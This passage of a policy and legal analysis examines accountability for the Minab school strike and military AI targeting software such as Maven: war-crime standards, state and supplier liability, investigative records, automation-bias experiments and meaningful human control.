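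Just Security prefers Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice as the basis for prosecuting Americans. Article 92 makes dereliction of duty an offence, and negligence is enough if the accused had a duty and knew or should have known about it. The table compares the three standards.

| What the officer had in mind | Rome Statute | Yugoslavia tribunal | US dereliction of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
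| Knew that the building was a school | War crime | War crime | Offence |
| Knew that it might well be civilian, and attacked without checking | Probably not a crime | War crime | Offence |
| Had a duty to check, and carelessly didn't | Not a crime | Not a crime | Offence |
| Checked properly and was misled | Not a crime | Not a crime | Not an offence |

Dereliction is a much less serious charge than a war crime. It also applies only to uniformed personnel, which leaves out civilian intelligence analysts, Palantir's employees and the defence secretary.

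Knowing a system's error rate can change which row an officer belongs in. An officer who knows that one in ten of its recommendations is wrong is aware of a risk, and could more easily deny that awareness without having seen a figure. Measuring a system's errors therefore makes an army's officers easier to convict, which gives the army a reason not to measure them. The duty to verify partly corrects this, because testing a system before relying on it is surely a feasible precaution in most cases. But no treaty sets an error rate above which approving a recommendation becomes reckless.

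### What commanders should have known

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that subordinates committed. Articles 86 and 87 of the Protocol require commanders to prevent and punish violations. Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander criminally liable if she knew, or should have known in the circumstances, that her forces were committing or about to commit crimes, and did not take all necessary and reasonable measures against those crimes.

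The prosecution faces a stricter test for civilian superiors than for military commanders, because it must show that the civilian knew about the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated them. Just Security applies roughly this test to military commanders too, and so overstates how hard it would be to prove a case against them.

Command responsibility is still little use against an honest error. A commander who learned that reviewers were recklessly approving unchecked names and let them continue could be liable, if a court accepted that their recklessness was criminal. But if an analyst sincerely believed the software, the analyst committed no crime for the commander to answer for. The software's error doesn't count as a subordinate's crime either, because a program can't commit a crime. However, a commander who personally approves a target is judged on her own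 knowledge, like any other attacker.

The Cove describes a hypothetical commander who has 90 seconds to authorise a strike that an ally's model has recommended with a confidence of 0.94. The meaning of that number partly determines what she should have known. It could mean that 94% of such targets proved genuine in tests, but those tests may have taken place in another country or against a different enemy. If nobody has told her what the score means, it is weak evidence that she was reckless, and it also gives her little reason to authorise the strike.

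### The UN mission's finding on Minab

On 17 September 2026, the UN's fact-finding mission on Iran reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack that killed or injured civilians or damaged civilian objects at Minab. The Times of Israel's *UN mission* reports that the investigators used satellite images, videos and expert advice, and interviewed 73 people for the whole report, which also accuses Iran's government of crimes against humanity. Their standard of proof is lower than a criminal conviction requires, and they cannot bring charges.

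The finding depends on recklessness. Common Dreams' *UN Experts Say US War Crimes Likely in Iran School, Sports Complex* quotes the mission's conclusion that the failure to update the databases and verify the building "went beyond mere negligence". The mission said the United States had struck while "aware of a substantial risk of striking a civilian object". It pointed to murals, school signs and play areas publicly visible before the attack. It also cited statements by President Trump and Hegseth that played down civilian protection and the laws of war.

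The mission concluded from the repeated hits that the school building was the intended point of impact. Truthout's *UN Inquiry Finds US Strike on Minab, Iran, That Killed 123 Children* describes this as a finding of intent to strike a civilian target. That overstates the conclusion, because people can deliberately aim at a building while being mistaken about what it is.

The evidence of awareness is weaker than the evidence of carelessness. The murals show that American planners could have discovered the school, and the speeches may show a general attitude to risk. Neither establishes that any particular person knew this target might be civilian, which a prosecutor would have to prove. Bo thinks the failure was so obvious that the targeting staff could hardly deny having intended or accepted the risk. But an analyst who never opened a recent photograph may not have realised there was a risk.

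Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* said that failing to recognise the school would indicate gross negligence, but that if the attackers knew it stood beside the base and struck without precautions, such as waiting until night, they would have acted recklessly. Most of what officials have told reporters fits gross negligence. The best evidence for recklessness would be the warnings about old data that CNN's sources described. If the Minab entry carried such a warning, whoever overrode it knew that the entry's label might be wrong.

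Some lawyers who criticize the war also doubt the finding. *The Iran IIFFM's Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (Opinio Juris, 2026) rejects the mission's reasoning on war crimes, although it says that the United States, Israel and Iran have all undoubtedly committed some during the conflict. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission's Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thinks the mission could have said more to make its case convincing. According to Kumar, more than 100 US-based experts in international law took a more cautious position in April, saying that the strike probably violated the laws of war and could also be a war crime if evidence of recklessness emerged.

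The Pentagon declined to comment on the mission's report and said its own investigation was continuing. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* quotes a White House spokeswoman as saying that the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, had "accomplished nothing for human rights". The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the Council. A senior official told the Los Angeles Times that the country "does not target civilians". That denies intent, but the mission alleged recklessness, and US officials did not say in these replies whether anyone had checked the building.

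A trial at the ICC is unlikely. Neither the United States nor Iran is a party to the Rome Statute, and the United States could veto a referral by the UN Security Council. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction by declaration, but this would also expose its own officials to investigation.

### What a state owes

A state is responsible for what its armed forces do, and a claimant doesn't have to show that any individual is guilty. This helps claimants when many people each contributed a little to an error. For example, if one office kept a false record, another failed to connect two databases and a third skipped a review, the failures together can put the state in breach of its duty to verify.

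A claimant must show that the state broke a rule. Just Security describes the ban on attacking civilian objects as an objective obligation, so striking a school violates it on its face. The United States holds that an attacker who reasonably and in good faith believed the target was lawful does not violate the ban. On that view, a state whose army takes every feasible precaution and still destroys a school has broken no rule and owes the families nothing.

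Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) explains that if there was a violation, the government owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation. The United States usually makes *ex gratia* payments instead, without admitting wrongdoing. It did so after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Iran sued at the International Court of Justice, and in 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the Iranian victims' families. Iran would find it harder to sue now, because in 2018 the United States announced its withdrawal from the 1955 friendship treaty that Iran had used for most of its cases at the court.

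In a 2016 article, the American law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should be liable for serious violations of the laws of war, which she called "war torts", without proof that anybody was at fault. A tort is a civil wrong, such as a factory polluting a neighbour's well, and is usually remedied with money, not prison. Crootof argued that an autonomous weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly, so nobody could be convicted of a crime.

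Her reasoning also applies to advice that a person honestly believed. In 2022, she extended the proposal to civilian harm from lawful attacks. Under the original proposal, the families in Minab would still need to establish a serious violation, and the United States could argue that its officers had acted reasonably. Under the extended version, the families would need to show only that an American attack had killed their relatives.

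Requiring states to compensate victims without proof of fault would give armies a financial reason to check targets, and victims would not have to wait for a criminal conviction. But a rich state might treat the payments as a fee for careless bombing. A bigger problem is that states would have to agree to the scheme and to a body that could enforce it, and those that bomb most have the least reason to agree.

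### Legal reviews of advisory software

Article 36 of the Protocol requires states to determine whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law in some or all circumstances. The United States isn't bound by this treaty rule but has reviewed new weapons under its own policies since the 1970s.

Software that ranks buildings as targets doesn't fire anything, so it is hard to call it a weapon. It might still be a means or method of warfare, because it helps determine what an army attacks and how quickly. This reading seems to fit the purpose of the legal review rule better, since an army would otherwise have to review a new missile but not the program that helps choose its targets.

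A decision support system may need more than one review. The Cove describes a live academic debate over whether these systems need another review when their model is updated, retrained or replaced. The order to remove Claude from Maven and the functions Palantir added after Minab are both changes of this kind. A review would not have found the false entry for the school, since reviewers examine a system and not every record in it. But reviewers could have asked what Maven does with a record nobody has checked for ten years, and whether its users know.

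### When a supplier can be liable

The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, and American law gives defence contractors considerable protection. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter pilot who drowned because he could not open the escape hatch. The US Supreme Court held that a contractor is shielded from claims over a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government about any dangers that the contractor knew of and the government did not.

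Palantir would presumably argue that Maven's specification never included finding faults in the intelligence. A claim that Palantir breached its duty to warn could be harder to answer if its staff at Central Command knew that officers expected Maven to catch outdated entries, though nobody has reported that the staff knew this.

Iranian families would face a further obstacle in *Koohi v. United States* (1992). Relatives of people killed on the airliner in 1988 had sued the US government and companies that helped build the Vincennes's Aegis system, and a federal appeals court dismissed the claims against both. The government has kept its immunity from suits over combat, and the court held that this immunity also barred claims against the makers of the weapons.

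Criminal charges against a supplier's employees are even less likely, since a prosecutor would generally have to show that they knowingly helped someone commit a crime. A defence ministry, as the customer, has more practical power over the supplier than the victims do. It can require a check for stale data in the contract, test the check and refuse to pay if it doesn't work.

### Whether existing law is enough

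The argument for leaving the law unchanged is that people still make the decisions. Commanders have always relied on fallible scouts, informants and maps. In 1999 the United States bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after reportedly using an outdated map, and no special law on maps was needed to establish that someone should have checked it. Article 57 already covers people who plan or approve attacks, and a separate rule for software might encourage officers to argue that their existing duties no longer apply.

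The opposing case is that a plausible recommendation can give everyone an excuse. The officer who approved it believed it, so he lacked criminal intent. If the screen showed no warning, he probably wasn't reckless either. If the officer committed no crime, his commander can't be held responsible for one. The analyst who left the old entry in place was at most negligent, and may be a civilian whom military law does not cover. The supplier met its contract. A more accurate system strengthens these excuses, because it is more reasonable to believe a program that has been right 99 times out of 100.

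This second argument is largely correct about criminal law, but the problem existed before the software. Kumar writes that the Pentagon has disciplined personnel in only a few cases of mistaken strikes. Software makes the problem worse by giving more people a respectable reason to believe a false record. Courts probably shouldn't respond by convicting people of war crimes for honest mistakes. Breaching the duties to verify, investigate and compensate doesn't require intent, and enforcing those duties would address most of what went wrong at Minab. But the state that owes them is usually the only one able to enforce them.

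### The records an investigator needs

States must investigate credible allegations of serious violations by their own forces. Prospect's *The US guided missile attack on a school in Minab* (2026) notes that the Pentagon's inquiry is a type that can lead to disciplinary sanctions. But Kumar found that earlier US inquiries, from Belgrade to a 2019 strike in Baghuz, Syria, examined whether personnel had followed the rules of engagement but did not investigate possible war crimes.

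In *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict*, Trumbull (2026) argues that this law is poorly suited to giving the public the quick clarity it wants after an attack kills civilians. Much depends on what the attackers knew, and they hold the records. The UN mission asked the United States for information and received no response. The table lists records that would help settle the main legal questions about Minab.

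| Record | What it could establish | What is public about Minab |
|---|---|---|
| Dated history of the target entry | Who could have corrected it, and when | An analyst reportedly noted the change in a separate tool in 2019. |
| Log of the images that reviewers opened | Whether anyone took feasible steps to verify the building | Reports describe seven-year-old imagery, but no log is public. |
| Copy of what the approving officer saw, including warnings | Whether the officer knew of a serious risk | Accounts leave unclear where the warnings appeared. |
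| Software version, settings and data sources | Whether a check for old data existed and was switched on | Palantir has changed Maven since the strike. |
| Contract, training material and orders | What users could reasonably expect, and whether the supplier met its specification | Only brief descriptions from Palantir and unnamed people are public. |

What the approving officer saw on screen matters most for criminal liability, but the record of it is easy to lose. A system may save the final approval but discard the warning before it, or an update may replace the model so that nobody can reproduce its recommendation. Armies also have little reason to record how long a reviewer looked at a target or which alternatives the software had filtered out, though either could show whether the reviewer did any real checking.

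The Cove proposes a record for every strike based on an AI recommendation, naming the model, its confidence score, the evidence used to verify the target and any doubts about the training data. It also suggests that operators read out the recommendation, its score, the model and the source of the data, and that the commander acknowledge each item before authorising the strike. This would take little effort and make it harder for a commander to claim later that nobody had mentioned a problem. The Asser Institute article adds that blockchain-based audit trails could help investigators. Such a trail can make later tampering easy to detect, but it won't contain warnings that the system never saved.

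## Whether a machine can be trusted, and how well people check its advice

Armed forces often say their people must trust AI before they will use it. *Trusting technology to wage war* (2024) adds that the public has to trust the armed forces and allies need confidence in one another's technology. In the philosopher Annette Baier's 1986 account of trust, the public can trust an army and one ally can trust another, but a soldier can only rely on a program.

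### Betrayal and disappointment

Baier argued that trusting people means depending on their goodwill, which leaves one open to betrayal, while relying on them doesn't require goodwill. Her example was the philosopher Immanuel Kant, whose habits were so regular that his neighbours could use him as a clock. If Kant had overslept one day, his neighbours might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them, because he hadn't kept to his routine for their sake.

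A program that labels trucks has no goodwill or ill will towards the analyst who reads the labels, so it can't betray her, although she may be disappointed when the labels are wrong.

Trust seems to depend on obligation rather than goodwill. A patient can trust a surgeon who dislikes him, because the surgeon has a professional duty to operate properly. Software has neither goodwill nor obligations. People do feel let down by machines, especially ones that talk, but that feeling does not show that the machine broke a promise.

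The distinction matters most after something goes wrong. Suppose a major assures an analyst that Maven checks the age of its records, without finding out whether it does. The analyst then has a complaint against the major, but not against Maven.

### Rifles, comrades and robots

In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) use "trust" more broadly. They allow that one type of trust depends only on judging something to be predictable or reliable, so people can have it in any artefact. In slides for a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, they call this "thin" trust, which consists of knowing what a thing will do in familiar circumstances. "Thick" trust consists of knowing why someone acts, which makes it possible to guess what they will do in new circumstances.

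A soldier needs only thin trust in her rifle but thick trust in the rest of her unit. Battles produce situations nobody trained for, so she has to predict what her comrades will do from what they believe and care about.

Roff and Danks consider autonomous weapons that make plans and adapt to changing conditions. A soldier can't be sure what such a weapon will do, because it adapts, and she can't work out its next move as she would a comrade's, because it has no human beliefs or desires. Roff and Danks conclude that more autonomy means less trust, at least for weapons of the near future.

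One suggested remedy is for a specialist to handle the weapon as a soldier handles a military dog. Others are for the whole unit to train with it, and for the army to change how it develops and buys such weapons so that everyone understands them. The handler is an appealing idea, but unlike a dog, the weapon can start behaving differently overnight because of a software update.

Their argument is weaker against decision support systems, which leave it to the user to act. She has to predict where the system's advice is likely to be wrong, rather than what the system will do next, and she can often check a particular recommendation against other evidence.

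*Principles into Practice*, a British guide to military ethics and AI, cites Roff and Danks and suggests that transparency can help operators develop interpersonal trust in autonomous weapons. On Baier's account, this confuses trust with reliance. A mechanic who understands an engine has better grounds for relying on it, but this isn't interpersonal trust, because the engine has no obligations to him.

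In 2011, Simpson, who compared autonomous weapons to bridges, had considered a different relationship, the one between robot soldiers and the civilians they patrol among. An army fighting insurgents may need local people's trust. Simpson thought this was the trust one person has in another to do something, which depends on the other's motives. A villager who trusts a soldier not to shoot believes that the soldier is both decent and well trained. If robots can't act from good character, villagers can't trust them in this way, however rarely they shoot the wrong person.

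The argument depends on the assumption that winning over civilians helps to win such wars, and there is surprisingly little evidence for that. It also applies less directly to software at a headquarters, because villagers will never encounter it. If villagers learn that a program helps choose targets, they will presumably direct their trust or distrust at the army that uses it.

### Trusting the people behind the machine

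Perhaps soldiers who say they trust a system really trust the people who built and tested it. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) makes a similar suggestion, using the German sociologist Niklas Luhmann's distinction between trust and confidence. Trust is a decision to depend on a particular actor, while confidence rests on laws, norms and benchmarks and may involve no decision. The paper suggests that confidence in an algorithm may be faith in the people who wrote and tested it and in the procedures they followed.

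This is why talk of betrayal sometimes makes sense. A supplier has an obligation to be honest, so it betrays the army that bought its product if it hides a failed test. An official who certifies a system without examining it betrays the army in the same way.

Trustworthy people can build an unreliable machine. Suppose an honest and careful engineer tests a launcher detector on daylight photographs of a desert. An officer can trust her completely and still have little reason to rely on the detector at night in a forest. He needs to know what she tested as well as whether she is honest. Some of Maven's users reportedly relied on a function that the supplier never offered, and trust in a supplier doesn't justify that.

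An army can therefore do without trust in its machines if it has good reasons to rely on them and knows when those reasons no longer hold. States seem to have reached a similar position. McFarland observes in *Reconciling Trust and Control* that their talks on regulating autonomous weapons concentrate on human control and hardly mention trusting the system to behave as desired.

### Calibrated reliance

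Engineers who study automation often use "trust" to mean something closer to reliance. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, define it as the attitude that an agent will help one achieve one's objectives under uncertainty and vulnerability. This definition is usually credited to the engineering researchers John Lee and Katrina See.

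In 2004, Lee and See called trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Reliance is likewise calibrated when people act on a machine's output as much as its performance justifies, and no more. Lee and See also wanted trust to be specific to each of a machine's functions. An analyst might have good reason to rely on Maven to combine maps but not to notice an old record, so a single level of trust in Maven would be wrong for one task or the other.

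People can trust a machine's advice too much or too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject a machine's advice in favour of one's own judgement, even when there is evidence that the machine does better.

A little algebra shows what calibration requires. Suppose a reviewer and a system each judge whether a person is a combatant. The system is right with probability a and the reviewer with probability h, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and

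chance that the system is the one that is right = a(1 − h) / (a(1 − h) + h(1 − a))

If the system is right 95% of the time and the reviewer 80%, the system is right in 83% of their disagreements. If the system's answers are coin tosses and the reviewer is right 72% of the time, the system is right in 28% of their disagreements, so she should keep her own answer.

These figures are averages, so a reviewer who can see a playground in the photograph should reject the target whatever the system's record. She also doesn't always have to choose between the two verdicts. If the system has an 83% chance of being right, there is a 17% chance that the person is a civilian, which is usually a good reason to look for more evidence before anyone attacks.

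The hard part is that reviewers seldom know a or h. Experiments can show what people do without them.

### Friendly or enemy aircraft

Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults, roughly 1,000 each in Australia, Britain, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden and the United States. The Russian and Chinese samples covered only people in cities. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's. In most rounds, an adviser then offered an opinion, and participants could change their answer.

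The survey described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either extensively tested or still being tested, but chance determined whether the advice was right.

Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds in which they could. With an AI adviser, the estimated rate was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew somewhat more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn attribute this pattern to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people with a little knowledge of a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

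The curve is plausible, but the differences are small and few people were at its upper end. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both quiz questions about AI correctly. Changing an answer also wasn't always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. In the practice rounds, participants identified about 53% of aircraft correctly, which is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice.

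Participants who got every practice aircraft wrong later changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who got them all right. Information about the AI's testing mattered mainly to people who already had a fairly favourable view of AI, so an army that publishes good test results may not persuade sceptics.

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the academy that trains US Army officers, with 702 people from the earlier survey aged 25 or under who had attended university. The cadets took the same test in May 2025. The analysis of errors used only the easier rounds, in which participants could check the aircraft's wings and tail against a guide.

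The cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9% of the rounds analysed, and the public did so in 9.0%. Those rounds include many in which the AI was right. When Kahn and colleagues looked only at rounds in which the AI was wrong and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of about 8% for the cadets and 18% for the public.

This is encouraging, but the cause of the difference is unclear. It could be the cadets' training in AI or their military training in general. The cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against the public's 52%. The statistical adjustment took account of practice scores, but it is hard to compare the cadets with a group that did little better than chance. The public had also taken the test in 2022, before ChatGPT made talking to an AI common.

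Horowitz told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now", though he thought it pointed the way for the rest.

The cadets also paid more attention than the public to what they were told about testing. They changed their answers 8.5% of the time when the adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the public hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues treat this as a sign of good calibration. Preferring a tested adviser is sensible, but in this experiment the description was unrelated to how often the advice was right, so the cadets were responding to the description, not to accuracy. If an army's officers rely on such descriptions, the descriptions need to be accurate.

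People can become careless when a machine performs well. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. A reviewer who has seen 99 correct recommendations in a row has little reason to expect that the next recommended target will be a school.

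### Random advice about whether to kill

Holbrook and colleagues found much more deference, even though the advice they gave people was much worse. They told participants they were operating an armed drone and showed them pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike. In each of 12 trials, participants saw eight aerial photographs for about two thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for either enemies or civilian allies. One photograph then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried.

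A robot then gave its opinion. It had introduced itself as fallible and said that the decision was up to the participant, but it could not process the images at all. It disagreed with the participant half the time, whether or not the participant was right. The participant answered again, and then fired a missile or withdrew.

The first experiment used 135 students, and the second used 423 Americans recruited online.

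| | Students | Online participants |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The online participants ended up less accurate than a coin toss, even though the robot's advice was random. If a person is right 65% of the time, a robot that disagrees with her at random is wrong in 65% of those disagreements, so she would be right in only 35% of them if she always followed it.

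The robot disagreed in only half of the trials, so the loss over the whole task was roughly half as large, about 9 percentage points for the students and 12 for the online group. That is still a large loss, given that the robot's advice was based on no information.

People were selective about deferring to the robot. Those who kept their answers had initially been more confident in them, and those who thought the robot was intelligent were more likely to give way. The robot's appearance mattered little. Online participants changed 67.9% of their answers when a talking humanoid disagreed and 65.1% when a plain machine disagreed in a text box.

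Participants were also less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than to change "enemy" to "civilian". Holbrook and colleagues infer that people might be less susceptible to bad advice to harm someone than to bad advice to hold back. If that holds in war, it is one of the more reassuring results in this research, although most participants still reversed their decisions about whether to fire.

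In the experiment, participants could check the robot's advice only against their memory once the symbol had disappeared, and no trial revealed the correct answer. The results therefore show how readily people defer when they are uncertain, rather than how often they neglect evidence in front of them. The easier aircraft rounds came closer to testing such neglect, and participants followed wrong advice much less often in them.

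Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, give an example of checking that works. A system flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a human reviewer looks at the video, sees no weapon, and stops the error from going further. She can do this without knowing how the system reached its conclusion, but she needs the video, enough time to watch it, and the authority to act on what she sees.

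One common proposal is to make people think before they see the machine's answer. Holbrook and colleagues cite a study in which such measures reduced overtrust in a task about planning healthy meals. However, their own participants had already committed to an answer before the robot spoke, and most still abandoned it when the robot disagreed. Thinking first probably helps most when people have more than their memory to reason from.

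### Rejecting good advice

People can also do harm by ignoring a machine that is right. According to Kahn and colleagues, the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, relied on their own mistaken judgement and shot it down. In the same few minutes, the captains of two nearby ships made the opposite mistake by deferring to Aegis.

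Horowitz and Kahn describe a contrasting case from 2003, in which two accidents involving Patriot air defence batteries killed three people. In both, an automated aid made an identification error, and the established practice was to default to the automated settings.

In the aircraft experiment, rejecting correct AI advice seems at first to be by far the more common problem. Kahn and colleagues report that cadets did so in 44.4% of the rounds analysed and the public in 45.1%, many times the rates at which either group followed wrong advice. The researchers conclude that whatever protects cadets from automation bias does not reduce algorithm aversion.

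These figures probably exaggerate aversion. The analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer, although Kahn and colleagues write that they selected rounds in which the AI contradicted it. The 236 cadets each played five easy rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved AI advice, which would make about 524 AI rounds. The analysis contains 516. If it does include rounds with agreement, a cadet who gave the right answer and kept it after the AI confirmed it would count as having rejected good advice.

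Even without that problem, keeping an answer doesn't show distrust of the machine. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that some participants may simply have been confident in their first judgement. The Vincennes case shows that rejecting good advice is a real danger, but we can't tell from this experiment how common it is.

### A reviewer with 18,900 names

The invented system described earlier, at its lower threshold, flagged 9,000 combatants and 9,900 other people. Suppose a reviewer checks the whole list.

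If she rejects 80% of the false flags, 1,980 get through, but if she defers to the system and rejects only 30%, 6,930 get through. The software is the same in both cases, so the difference of 4,950 people comes entirely from her checking.

Reviewers will also reject some real combatants. Suppose the careful reviewer rejects 10% of them and the deferential one 2%. The table also includes a distrustful reviewer, who rejects 60% of the list without looking at it.

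| Reviewer | Other people approved | Combatants approved | Combatants among those approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9,900 | 9,000 | 48% |
| Careful | 1,980 | 8,100 | 80% |
| Deferential | 6,930 | 8,820 | 56% |
| Distrustful | 3,960 | 3,600 | 48% |

The distrustful reviewer rejects more names than anyone else, but the list she approves is no more accurate than the one she started with. It is shorter, which spares some civilians, but removing names at random would have done the same. A high rejection rate therefore isn't proof of good checking. An army could measure how well reviewers check by secretly adding names it knows to be wrong and counting how many they catch. Airports do something similar by inserting images of weapons into X-ray scans of luggage.

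Even the careful reviewer approves 1,980 people who are not combatants. If the army attacks everyone on her list, about one in five of the people it attacks will be non-combatants. That error rate would be appalling for deciding whom to kill, though review at this standard would be respectable if the army were only choosing people to investigate.

A second reviewer who also caught 80% of the false flags that reached her would reduce the number to 396. But this assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. If both look at the same outdated record, the second will probably believe it for the same reason as the first.

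Checking also takes time. At 20 seconds each, the 18,900 names would take 105 hours. At ten minutes each, they would take 3,150 hours, or nearly 40 days for ten people working eight hours a day. Wood and Rebera argue that judgement is a finite resource. A commander who lowers the threshold increases the amount needed, and unless the reviewers get more time or more colleagues, they will have to look less closely at each name.

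### From experiments to war

None of these experiments reproduces a targeting cell. Holbrook and colleagues write that their task "bears no resemblance" to real military procedures and call for studies of people with relevant expertise. Officers have training, colleagues and often better evidence than a briefly shown photograph, which should help them catch errors, but they may also be tired, frightened and under orders to find more targets.

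The experiments also differ from real use in how often the advice is wrong. In the experiments it was wrong about half the time, which gave participants plenty of chances to become suspicious. A real system with that error rate would soon lose its users. A good system rarely makes mistakes, and the review by Lyell and Coiera suggests that people are worse at catching rare ones. Cadets who resist bad advice in a twelve-minute survey might not resist it in the third week of a campaign.

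The experiments also tested only one form of automation bias, errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues point out that their design could not measure errors of omission, in which people fail to act because the machine gave no warning. Yet the reported over-reliance on Maven before the Minab strike was mainly of this second kind, since staff apparently took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound.

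Most research on serving officers relies on their stated opinions. For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko surveyed senior officers in October 2023 at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, where many future American generals and admirals study. Each officer read nine invented scenarios in which the army used a new AI technology in a large war, and rated how much they trusted the technology. Lushenko varied the technology's purpose, accuracy and autonomy, who regulated it, and the casualties.

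On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Civilian deaths had the largest effect, and trust fell to 0.47 in the scenarios with the most deaths. One officer wanted accuracy above 95% from strike systems "without a human to hold accountable".

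These attitudes are reasonable, and they are evidence against the idea that officers will accept any advice a machine gives. But Lushenko defines trust as deciding to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably, and the survey measured only what officers said about imaginary systems whose accuracy they were told. In practice, officers may not know the accuracy, and someone who distrusts AI in principle can still approve its recommendations at the end of a long shift. A 2025 study of senior British officers, which Lushenko cites, found that they weigh broadly similar considerations, but it was also a study of attitudes.

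Evidence from actual wars is thin and disputed. In the best-known account of checking, the Israeli officer said he spent about 20 seconds on each of Lavender's targets. Kahn and colleagues, citing a Washington Post report, think the early accounts of reviews lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that the results reflected the confidence levels that commanders had agreed to accept. If they are right, the more important failure of checking, if there was one, was by those commanders. Logs of how long reviewers spent and what they opened would help to settle the dispute.

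The experiments establish that having a person present doesn't guarantee that errors are corrected, and that the quality of checking varies greatly with skill and with whether there is anything to check against. They don't provide an error rate for any real army. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* goes further and argues that the main risks of military AI come from how people use and over-rely on it, rather than from the technology itself. That is a little too generous to the technology, since the reviewer with 18,900 names has a hard job partly because more than half of them are wrong.

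### How responsible overseers feel

People may check more carefully when they feel answerable for the result. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) studied how that feeling changes when a machine narrows someone's choices. They had 274 people recruited online watch videos from a simulated delivery drone. In each of ten flights, the drone met a problem such as bad weather, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose an action.

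The screen always listed six actions, but an AI system greyed out the ones it classed as unsafe. Depending on their group, participants had six, four, two or one left to choose from. They could also reject every option. The drone crashed in the last flight whatever they did, so that everyone experienced a failure before rating their own responsibility on a seven-point scale.

Participants with one selectable action felt less responsible than those in every other group. They also felt they had done less to cause the crash and had known less about the situation. Having two actions instead of six made no detectable difference. Ratings of the developer's responsibility were similar across groups. The findings about the AI are less clear, because the abstract reports no change in ratings of the AI, while the results describe a difference between the groups with one action and six.

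The group left with only one action made the best decisions, because the AI had removed the wrong actions. Having fewer options did not measurably help any other group. The only restriction that improved safety therefore left people with nothing to decide, which raises the question of what purpose the human served.

Feeling responsible is different from being responsible. A person may feel guilty about an accident she could not have prevented, or feel nothing about one she caused. Faas and colleagues also used a mostly reliable AI, and a crashed delivery drone is much less serious than a bombed house. They did not test whether people who feel less responsible also check the AI's advice less.

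Still, the result helps in judging how armies ask people to approve targets. It suggests that having two options, to approve or reject a strike, may be enough to make a reviewer feel responsible. But participants in the drone study could technically reject every action too, an option Faas and colleagues call a pseudo-choice. They did so in fewer than 2% of decisions, probably because rejecting everything could not save the drone.

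Rejecting a target can save someone, so it should be a real choice. It is not one if the reviewer has no evidence on which to reject a target, or if her superiors send every rejected name back until somebody approves it.

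## What counts as meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people understand a use of force well enough, and have enough time and power over it, to be answerable for it. Many governments accept some version of this, but they disagree about how much a person has to know and whether the requirement applies to every attack or only to a weapon as a whole. The debate began with autonomous weapons, but the requirement applies just as well to a reviewer who approves targets without any real means of rejecting them.

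### A phrase from 2013

The campaign group Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013, just after a British minister told Parliament that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Article 36 thought this promised very little, since a human always sets some of the limits on a weapon's mission. It pointed to a 2011 doctrine note in which the Ministry of Defence imagined a drone that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a supervisor. According to the note, letting the drone fire on the basis of its own sensors would be "only a small technical step", and would be legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war.

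Article 36 set out three minimum requirements. The people responsible for an attack need information about the target area, the mission, the weapon's effects and why a particular object was suggested as a target. An operator must take a positive action to start the attack. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

Article 36 was writing about killer robots, but its first requirement also suits targeting software well. An officer who can see that a building is ranked fourth, but not why, lacks the information the group had in mind. The second requirement is much less useful here, because pressing any approval button satisfies it.

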